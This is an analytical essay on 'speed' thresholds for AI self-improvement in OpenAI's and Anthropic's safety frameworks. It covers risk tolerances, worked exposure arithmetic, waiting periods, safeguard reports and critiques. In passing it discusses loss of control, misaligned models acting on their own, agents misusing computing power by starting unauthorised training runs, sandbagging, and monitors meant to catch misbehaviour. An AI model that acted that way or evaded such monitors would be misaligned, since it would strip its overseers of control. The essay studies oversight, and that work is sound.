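Faster progress also brings benefits sooner, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case for them from the standpoint of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could cure diseases and slow or reverse ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, an immediate launch would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 per cent.

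When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's models often favour a delay, typically of less than ten years. The delays are longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate to slow rate. If it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely progresses, most people gain little by waiting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

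The benefits could easily outweigh the deaths in the invented example. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If the model that creates the biological danger also prevented one death in a thousand, bringing it forward by 12 months would save about 62,000 lives, roughly a hundred times the 600 expected deaths from a doubling.

Several things weaken this comparison. Medicines need trials, factories and doctors, so the slow institutions that delay safeguards may also delay the benefits. Developers may also be able to speed up useful technologies more than dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything. Bostrom's result depends heavily on counting only people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,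 he replied to a critic that he would not endorse this as his overall view. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept much less risk of extinction for the same medicines.

Caputo and colleagues think risk managers should consider benefits but cannot yet compare them well with harms. For now, they recommend that risk tiers focus on harm. The biological entry already does this, since nobody subtracts the lives saved by new vaccines from the deaths in an attack. A developer that applies the same rule to speed should leave out the medicines faster progress might bring, but should still count any shortening of a dangerous period, because that reduces the harm itself.

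### Ranges, scenarios and guesses

Supporters of a speed category can accept this uncertainty and offer a range. In the original example, suppose nobody knows whether safeguard work will stay at its ordinary speed or double it, and the monthly chance of an attack could be ten times higher or lower than 1 per cent. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would then cause between zero and 6,000 expected deaths. The range is wide, but it shows that the developer most needs to know how fast safeguard work can go, because that determines whether there is any extra harm.

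Caputo and colleagues recommend working from scenarios when even a range of severity estimates would mean little. Risk managers would choose a representative set of harmful scenarios, then treat a scenario occurring in full as the highest tier and partial signs of it as lower tiers. Caputo and colleagues single out loss of control as a harm whose severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. It is also the harm that OpenAI connects most closely with self-improvement.

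A developer could write such a scale for speed. In the lowest tier, it would finish its safety tests late but before anyone used the model. In a middle tier, its staff would use models with dangerous capabilities for months before the safeguards were ready. In the highest, it would no longer know what its newest models could do or be able to stop them. The developer could then rank speed against its other risks without inventing a death toll. But a critic could point out that only the highest tier describes a catastrophe, which is loss of control. The lower tiers describe exposure, and how bad that is still depends on what happens during the delay.

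The defenders' other reply is that the figures for ordinary categories are guesses too. OpenAI gives no probability for the millions of deaths in its biological entry. Estimates of loss of control vary widely. The AI Futures Project suggests 75 per cent, while Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer that accepts loss of control as a category on such evidence can hardly reject speed just because its severity is uncertain.

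The comparison is partly fair, but the uncertainty about speed is of a different kind. If the biological estimate in the example is wrong by a factor of ten either way, the model causes between 10 and 1,000 expected deaths a month, and its help to attackers is harmful across that whole range. The estimate for speed could be zero, and if safeguards are already late and speed up along with everything else, faster progress saves lives. An analyst can't determine whether faster progress is harmful just by widening the range.

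Better measurement might settle the question. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how quickly AI is automating safety research compared with capabilities research, starting with tests of AI systems on research tasks and surveys of staff. Randomised trials that compare people's performance with and without AI would give stronger evidence but cost more. For now, they say, it is unclear whether AI raises productivity as much in safety teams as in others. Even if surveys showed safety teams keeping up, a developer would still have to find out how long regulators, hospitals and other outsiders take to do their part, since their work could prolong the period of vulnerability.

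## How much acceleration is too much?

A developer that could estimate the harm from faster progress would still have to decide how much of it to accept. Risk managers call the most they will accept a risk tolerance, and they define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits has to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

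### From a tolerated harm to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on these industries to recommend how AI developers should choose their thresholds. A developer would first set a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm, then map the routes by which a model could lead to it. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the risk along those routes would exceed the limit.

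Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a biological attack with 10,000 deaths. If it expects ten groups a year to attempt one, each group may have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help. Biologists would then estimate how much help would give a typical group that chance, and the developer would set its threshold there, or lower to leave a margin.

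Koessler and colleagues don't want developers to base release decisions on such figures alone, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and treating the risk limit as one of several considerations in setting them. They also noticed that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could cause great harm but rarely how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may not have access to the model and society may strengthen its defences.

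### Running the same steps for a rate

The steps can produce a limit on speed if the developer starts from a harm that speed makes more likely. In the invented biological example, the capability is due in 24 months, safeguards will be ready in 18, and each month of exposure carries a 1 per cent chance of an attack. If the developer will accept a 3 per cent chance of an attack before the safeguards are ready, it can allow three months of exposure. The capability must therefore not arrive before month 15, so the fastest acceptable pace is 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6 times the ordinary one.

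With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the limit falls only to about 1.4. But if AI also doubles the speed of safeguard work, the safeguards are ready after nine months. The capability can then arrive as early as month six within the original tolerance, which raises the limit to 4. The limit, like the severity, therefore depends mostly on the speed of safeguard work and much less on how much risk the developer will accept.

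Regulators in other industries accept far smaller risks than these. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Under such limits, the developer in the example could accept almost no exposure, so safeguard work would have to move at least three quarters as fast as AI progress, whatever the exact tolerance. OpenAI set itself a similar condition on 18 November 2026, writing that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" as their capabilities accelerate, but it gave no number.

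A rate limit can also follow from the period a tolerance covers. Aviation sets its risk limits per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry sets them per year of running a reactor. If every new generation of models brings a fixed chance of disaster, a yearly tolerance caps the number of generations a developer may build in a year. OpenAI's 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks per generation is 2.6 generations a year. If, for illustration, the risk were 1 in 5,000 per generation and the tolerance were 1 in 1,000 per year, the developer could build five generations a year, or 1.9 times the 2024 pace. This is close to Anthropic's doubling only because of the numbers chosen. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per generation, the limit would be about 3.8 times the 2024 pace.

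If the developer set its tolerance per model generation instead, as aviation does per flight-hour, speed would no longer affect the calculation. A yearly limit protects the people alive during a fast decade, while a limit per model generation suits someone who cares about the total risk of reaching a given level of technology. Risk analysis can't show which limit is right.

Either calculation also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues advise developers to state the risk that AI adds in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An acceleration factor is also relative, so it has the same weakness. Doubling the pace of AI progress may do no harm if safeguards would have been ready two years early, while a much smaller increase could be serious if they were already late.

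### What the 5x and 2x figures allow

OpenAI's Critical level requires the fivefold pace to hold for "several months", but the company doesn't say how many. If it means six, a laboratory would make progress that would have taken 30 months at the 2024 pace before meeting this indicator, or six and a half generations at four weeks each. If it means three, the equivalent is 15 months.

Anthropic sets no minimum duration for its doubling, and it can treat the threshold as crossed based on an expectation, as it did in November.

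The two figures are easier to compare using Anthropic's example of effective scaleup, which is ninefold in a baseline year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. By the same arithmetic, a year at five times the speed would give 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The table applies this to six months and assumes that the two companies have the same baseline, though their baselines may differ.

| Pace | Progress made in six months, at the ordinary pace | Progress beyond what was due | Effective scaleup in six months |
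|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 6 months | None | 3-fold |
| 2x | 12 months | 6 months | 9-fold |
| 5x | 30 months | 24 months | 243-fold |

A laboratory working at five times the normal speed would get two years ahead of schedule in six months, while one working at double speed would need two years to get that far ahead.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling productivity without adding computing power for experiments makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. The computing power used for training still grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

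Under the same assumption, OpenAI's fivefold pace looks far off. If computing power still grows threefold a year, the rest of the progress has to come from algorithms, which would need to improve as much in one year as they ordinarily do in nine. Researchers would need to be about 81 times as productive. That figure is only a rough guide, because Cotra didn't apply her assumption to changes this large, but it suggests that a company could change drastically before it reached OpenAI's lagging indicator.

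Neither company derives its figure from a level of harm it would tolerate. OpenAI states how severe a harm must be for its framework to cover it, but sets no limit on how likely such a harm may be. It asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also doesn't explain why its oversight would fail at five times the 2024 pace but not at three.

Anthropic wants the whole industry to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" but doesn't put a number on that either. It intends its threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, to catch the onset of recursive self-improvement. That is a sensible reason to watch for a sharp change in pace, but it doesn't show how much harm would come with a doubling, or why the threshold should be a factor of 2 rather than 1.5.

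### An outside critique of OpenAI's line

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody could measure the threshold, and that OpenAI alone judges whether a model has crossed it.

On lateness, the author takes "several months" to mean six and concludes that roughly three years of progress would build up before OpenAI had to act. Six months at 5x is actually 30 months of progress, and six of those would have happened anyway. But the author also assumes, to be charitable, that the pace jumps straight from 1x to 5x and stays there. If it instead climbed steadily over the preceding six months, the climb would add another 18 months of progress, for a total of 48. Three years is therefore a fair rough estimate, and perhaps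 a low one.

OpenAI's other indicator for Critical, an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, could in principle be met first. The author dismisses it because there would be no time left to prepare once a model already did research better than the best people. That seems a little hasty, since a laboratory might build such an agent some months before it had enough computing power to run many copies. Those months would be useful, though few compared with the time that large safety projects take.

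The complaint about self-certification is based on the GPT-5.5 system card, in which OpenAI reported the model's safety tests. Outside groups, including the US and British governments' AI institutes, tested the model's biological or cyber skills, and another examined it for sandbagging. Self-improvement was the only Tracked Category for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators. The author wants independent bodies to decide whether a company has crossed the threshold.

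Many experts share the underlying worry. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists from universities, companies, governments and civil society about 98 statements on thresholds. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They also saw a danger that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

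The author's argument about measurement is less convincing as a criticism of OpenAI in particular. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, and both omissions are faults. The author adds that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the margin of error, because Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, can place the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency only between 4.5 and 14.3 months. But the ends of that range differ by a factor of about 3.2, so a fivefold acceleration would probably be detectable, while a doubling would fall within the range.

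Poor measurement is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's lower threshold. The Indian Express reports that METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that includes values on both sides of the threshold. Lowering a threshold gives an earlier warning but makes it harder to tell whether progress has crossed it. The author is right, however, that much recent improvement has come from training methods applied after a model's initial training, whose contribution researchers can measure even less precisely.

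### A task length in place of a rate

The author proposes that OpenAI halt development when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and cares more that OpenAI commit to something concrete in advance.

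The author assumes that horizons double every three and a half months and forecasts that companies would have about two years to prepare. That forecast depends on the starting horizon. Two years allow nearly seven doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 116. A model would have to start from a horizon of only about three hours to reach two months of full-time work, or about 330 hours, in that time. From a horizon of 12 hours, it would take about 17 months. The author may have counted two months as round-the-clock time, which would overstate the time companies have.

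The proposal turns the speed threshold into an ordinary capability threshold. A laboratory that reached a two-month horizon would have to halt whether it got there slowly or quickly, and one moving at five times the usual pace below that horizon could continue. This is probably an advantage for anyone who thinks the danger lies in what AI researchers can do. It doesn't help someone who fears that governments and hospitals will have too little time to adapt, because that warning has to come before the capability does.

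The replacement has measurement problems too. Testing a two-month horizon requires tasks that take skilled people two months, and these are expensive to create and slow to time. A model that completes half of such tasks in a test may also be much less useful in a real laboratory, because someone has to check which ones it got wrong. The figure is also no more closely tied to a tolerated level of harm than OpenAI's is, since it describes how long a paper takes to write.

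### Tolerances missing from other categories

Speed thresholds lack a stated tolerance, which is common in safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

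Stelling and colleagues give two reasons why a stated risk tolerance matters. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see or dispute that level. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. The scores are limited evidence because they cover only what companies wrote down, involve subjective judgement, and measure the frameworks against an ideal that one of the paper's co-authors had helped develop.

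The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers' 2025 policies with the European code, which calls for clear, measurable limits on acceptable risk and a justification for them. It found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its thresholds, and that three Chinese developers had published no framework.

The Institute also found that the two companies' thresholds were all qualitative except the highest levels for AI research. Speed is thus the most quantitative category in both frameworks, although its numbers measure progress rather than risk. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a similar threshold, without a number, for models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates.

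Numerical limits in other categories are not always tied to harm either. Elon Musk's company xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The Institute points out that xAI did not tie these limits to any particular threat. It would be hard to defend a dishonesty rate of just under half as a considered tolerance for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

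Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy moved further from a fixed tolerance. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but it now presents that aim as a recommendation for the whole industry. It still has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, but it may justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models make its own contribution relatively small. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

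Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. Koessler and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which each company takes more risk because it expects its competitors to do the same. They consider governments the most legitimate bodies to set risk tolerances, because the people who bear the risk are mostly outside the companies. OpenAI conceded something similar in its essay of 30 November, which says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, though it does not ask society to decide how fast AI should reach that point.

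### Whether a tripwire needs a tolerance

Defenders of the two speed thresholds can reply that a warning line doesn't need to be derived from a tolerable level of risk. People install smoke alarms without first calculating what yearly chance of dying in a fire they would accept. Because a late alarm may be fatal and a false one does little harm, a sensitive setting is reasonable even if nobody can justify it exactly. Deriving an acceleration factor from a risk tolerance could even be worse, because it would make a chain of guesses look like a calculation.

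The reply works well for Anthropic, whose threshold is fairly low. The company plans to respond to a crossing with better security, monitoring and reporting, which would be worth having even after a false alarm. A threshold works as intended when models cross it before they become dangerous. METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed it but posed low risk is consistent with that.

It works much less well for OpenAI's Critical level, where the response is to halt development. Halting would be a major sacrifice, so OpenAI would need a better reason than a round number. The fivefold figure isn't conservative either. In the biological example, the limit was 1.6 times the ordinary pace if safeguard work didn't speed up and 4 times if it doubled, so OpenAI's line would come too late in both cases. Those inputs are invented, but OpenAI hasn't published any others, and calling a line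 conservative implies having at least a rough idea of where the danger begins.

Defenders can also reply that other categories fail the standard critics apply to speed. Neither company's biological entry gives the probability of an attack, and few categories would remain if the lack of a tolerance were a reason to drop one.

The missing tolerance is therefore no reason to single out speed for removal. But a tolerance would be easier to set in biology, where the developer already knows which harm to limit and can ask experts how much a model helps an attacker. To set one for speed, a developer must first choose a harm, such as an epidemic or a loss of control, and estimate how long the safeguards against it will take. The limit on speed would then come from the tolerances in the other categories.

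Those limits would probably differ, and the lowest would apply. If the biological safeguards were adequate up to 1.6 times the ordinary pace and the cyber safeguards up to 3 times, the developer would have to act at 1.6. Even that limit might be too high, because small increases in risk across several categories can add up to more than anyone meant to accept. US launch regulators once set separate limits on the risk from a rocket's debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 in a million, but later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A developer could likewise set one tolerance for the total risk across its categories and slow down when faster progress threatened to push the total above it.

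## What safeguards could be sufficient against speed?

Once a developer has decided how much risk it will accept, it has to show that its safeguards keep the risk within that limit. OpenAI's written procedure for this suits biological weapons fairly well, but it is hard to apply to a faster pace of AI research.

### How OpenAI judges a safeguard

When a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the model's planned use could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way of measuring how well they work, and a score they must reach. Staff put this into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any known weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend going ahead, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

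OpenAI considers two main routes to harm, which are misuse by a malicious person and harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. Against misuse, the company might show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when people try to trick it, or that monitors catch misuse in time. Against misalignment, OpenAI might show that the model cannot act alone for long enough to do damage, or that it lacks access to the tools it would need.

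In the invented biological example, an unprotected model gives attackers a 1 per cent chance of success each month and causes 100 expected deaths a month. If refusals stop 95 per cent of attempts and monitors catch 90 per cent of the rest, only 0.5 per cent of attempts get through and expected deaths fall to 0.5 a month. A real report would have to allow for attackers who keep trying and for tricks that fool both the refusals and the monitors. Still, OpenAI can measure both percentages by paying people to attack its safeguards.

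### A Safeguards Report for acceleration

Suppose a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement and OpenAI wants to use it for research. The model could speed up research so much that new models arrive faster than staff can test them, and a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. This could happen without a malicious user or a misaligned model, so evidence that the model refuses bad requests or follows instructions doesn't address the problem.

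Faster testing would be a safeguard against speed, and a company could measure how well it works. It could train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability and record how often its testers find it. If they found nine out of ten in four weeks but only six in one week, the company would know roughly how many more abilities its testers miss on a rushed schedule. It would still learn little about how well they find abilities that nobody had thought to hide.

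The remaining risk is harder to estimate because it comes from models that don't exist yet. Each model could pass its own report while the time to test the next one kept shrinking.

OpenAI's standard claim that a model lacks access to what it needs would work here. A model without computing power for experiments can't speed up research, but the company then loses the research too. OpenAI can usually avoid this tradeoff in biology. It notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, since a model that refuses to help with weapons can still help other biologists. With acceleration, the benefit the company wants is largely the same thing that creates the danger.

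### What the frameworks attach to the category

Almost all the safeguards that the two companies attach to their speed categories act on something other than speed.

| Measure | What it acts on | Effect on the developer's own pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: security controls | Theft of the model | None |
| OpenAI, Critical: halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | All further development | Stops it, then allows any pace |
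| Anthropic: ambitious research projects on security | Theft by the best-resourced attackers | None |
| Anthropic: full logs of AI development, which AI systems search for problems | Insiders, both people and AI systems | None |
| Anthropic: alignment assessments | Misaligned behaviour | None |
| Anthropic: better internal attacks on its own safeguards | Misuse by users | None |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports with outside review | What outsiders know | None |
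| Anthropic: delay while it has a significant lead | Its own development and deployment | Slows it until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |

OpenAI's entry for self-improvement at the High level is the least extensive. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It doesn't list the same requirement for self-improvement, although a model that acts as a research assistant would work mostly inside the company. It does plan to require a misalignment report for a model at High in any category if the model can also carry out long, harmful plans without direction.

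Security controls make it harder for a thief to use a stolen model to speed up research elsewhere. This limits how many groups accelerate, but it doesn't slow the company that owns the model.

OpenAI's halt does affect the speed of development, but the company also prescribes it for Critical models in biology and cybersecurity. The halt ends when OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which could consist entirely of monitoring and protection against theft. Development could then resume at five times the 2024 pace.

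Anthropic promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that crosses its speed threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The promise covers only this case, in which Anthropic would lose little by waiting. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

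One of Anthropic's other measures is good evidence that AI can speed up safeguard work. The company wanted its internal testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) declared this goal complete, more than two months early. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. If the outsiders typically took four weeks, the system was at least 14 times as fast.

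Anthropic judged its own success here, and only in biology. Finding a weakness faster also doesn't mean fixing it faster. Other safeguards are slower. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set 1 July 2027 as the target for broadly strengthening the company's internal security. That date is nearly eight months after Anthropic told investors that it had met its speed threshold.

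### Recommendations that set no pace

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* presents four recommendations from a workshop. By the time AI agents do most of a company's research, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and makes sure they are safe. The company should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission. By the time agents can rapidly produce dangerous capabilities, developers should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and protect their software against hackers and their own AI systems.

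None of these recommendations is a speed limit, but the one on understanding could act as one. The paper adds that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A developer that took the recommendation on understanding literally would have to slow down whenever its agents ran more experiments than its staff could properly understand, unless it found help it had good reason to trust.

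Telling governments early has an effect similar to slowing AI development. If the DNA suppliers and hospitals in the biological example learn of the danger three months sooner and start work at once, the exposure window shrinks by three months, just as it would if the capability arrived three months later. The paper suggests that governments could continuously test models that companies use only internally, and might need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

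According to the paper, most of the recommended practices need more than two years of preparation. If AI progressed at twice the ordinary pace, a developer starting today would finish preparing after more than four years' worth of ordinary progress, or more than ten years' worth at five times the pace. The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they would not require a developer that reached one unprepared to stop.

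### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed measures that act on the pace more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

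Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for new models with significantly greater capabilities, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod because it keeps a loop of self-improvement from running out of control.

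The wait may slow progress less than it seems, because the company can keep using its older models in the meantime. In the earlier example, the first generation takes 12 months and each new model makes research one and a half times as fast. The table shows how long generations five to eight would take if each new model had to wait while the company kept using the older ones.

| Wait before a new model may help with research | Time to build generations five to eight |
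|---|---|
| None | 5.7 months |
| 14 days | 6.3 months |
| 60 days | 8.0 months |
| 90 days | 9.0 months |

A wait of 14 days barely changes the schedule. The longer waits stretch it by about 40 to 60 per cent, but the gaps between generations still keep shrinking. Under the 60-day rule, a new model appears roughly every five weeks by the eighth generation, so staff would start studying each model before finishing with the last. A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Without such evasion, each model would still get 60 days of study before it helped build others, which is much of what Amodei wants from the rule.

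Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. This treats speed more like an ordinary risk than the 14-day rule does, because the delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work.

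Anthropic has no general rule yet for how fast it may develop AI. Its roadmap of 19 October sets a target of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If it decides not to publish one, it will explain why.

### Thresholds that wait for safeguards

On the same day, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that developers could not cross until they had shown their safeguards were sufficient. Its proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities could rise as safety techniques improve.

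OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity and partly on other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction, and OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it, which makes it attractive as a common standard. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can help make a weapon, and later training can make a model much more useful without improving its general prediction of text.

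For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. This focus comes closer than anything in the Preparedness Framework to a test of whether safeguards for self-improvement are sufficient. A company could give a model chances to misbehave, measure how often its monitors notice, and refuse to continue if that rate is below an agreed level.

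Amodei's last principle, pacing the frontier, is similar. According to Diario TI, he prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and block models that cross them without matching gains in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds.

A threshold of this kind delays a capability until the safeguards are ready, whereas a waiting period delays it for a fixed time. In the biological example at five times the ordinary pace, the capability arrives after 4.8 months and the safeguards after 18. A single 60-day wait would delay the capability by two months at most, leave people exposed for about 11 months, and cut the expected deaths only from 1,320 to about 1,120. Repeated waits would add up, but their total length would not depend on how long the safeguards take. A threshold that every developer respected would hold back the capability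 until month 18 and prevent all of the expected deaths.

A threshold works only against dangers that someone has thought to test for, while a waiting period gives staff time to study a new model whatever its dangers turn out to be. A developer worried about harms it hasn't anticipated therefore has good reason to want both.

### If slowing down is the only cure

If slowing down were the only sufficient safeguard, one might conclude that speed itself was the hazard. A developer can guard against biological weapons by blocking the routes from a model's knowledge to harm, without removing the knowledge. The surest safeguard against rapid progress, however, is to slow it, which reduces the quantity that the threshold measures.

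A remedy can work without acting on the hazard. A ship's captain slows down in fog because the lookout can't see far enough to avoid rocks at full speed. Slowing down doesn't remove the rocks, which are the hazard, but it is sufficient because it fits the ship's speed to how far ahead the crew can see. With good radar, the captain could safely go faster, and in clear weather full speed would be routine.

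AI progress seems to fit this description, because developers can also close the exposure window by speeding up the safeguards. Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses is a real but narrow example. Amodei's September argument also depends on how the time is used, since he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that automated research could "further amplify" other risks, including loss of control.

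The pacing measures support the same reading, since none of them limits the acceleration factor. A laboratory could respect a 60-day wait and still move at five times the ordinary pace by buying more chips. It could pass each of OpenAI's thresholds at ten times the pace if its safeguards were ready. Classing these measures as speed rules is defensible, but the waiting period is meant to prevent unsupervised automation of research, and the thresholds are meant to prevent models from becoming too capable before safeguards are ready.

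The defender's strongest argument concerns human understanding. AI may make tests and software repairs many times faster, but people can't read and think five times faster. If safety requires people to understand how each new model came about, automated checking can't replace them, and slowing down is the only sufficient safeguard. Amodei says he wants a speed limit to keep people involved in AI development. Even then, the limit would depend on how much the staff can follow, which training, better tools and more staff might increase. It would be a limit on progress relative to understanding, and nobody has yet measured how fast progress can go before people stop understanding it.

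Putting the remedy in one company's framework also has a practical limit, because a lone delay postpones a dangerous capability only by as much as the company is ahead. If its nearest rival is three weeks behind, a six-week delay postpones the capability by only three weeks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger form of this argument when the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause, saying that stopping training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). That overstates the case somewhat, since Anthropic has now delayed its next model by six weeks and put the time to use. But one developer slowing down is not a sufficient safeguard against the speed of the whole industry, which is why both companies now ask for common rules.

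### Who a speed limit would favour

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that common rules would protect the companies asking for them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the law and shut out newcomers. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

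Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal from June, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up like Argil would almost certainly be exempt. That answers the complaint about lawyers' fees, but the rules, which the leading companies would have helped write, would start to apply to a firm just as it became a serious rival to them.

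The waiting period may favour the leader less than Le Pogam suggests. It applies when a company produces a significantly more capable model, so a follower that is only catching up might not have to wait. Anthropic's current practice is less favourable to rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. But its own researchers can use a new model after 14 days, so it may have months of help from a model nobody else can buy.

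Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing self-improvement, proposed in June what he thought would be a sincere way to slow it. He said the laboratory with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The frontier could still advance under this rule, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one and would have to stop only after taking the lead. Howard was therefore wrong to claim that the frontier would stop advancing by definition. But the rule would probably spread power more evenly, which a waiting period doesn't do.

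Limits could also favour rivals who don't accept them. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies", and President Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei replies that binding law would cover every American frontier company, and that the United States has room for some caution because its models are generally six to 12 months ahead of China's. If each 60-day wait delayed American progress by the full 60 days, three to six waits would use up that lead. In the example above, where older models keep working, the early waits would delay progress by only about 20 days each, so the lead would last much longer. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to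 slow China directly.

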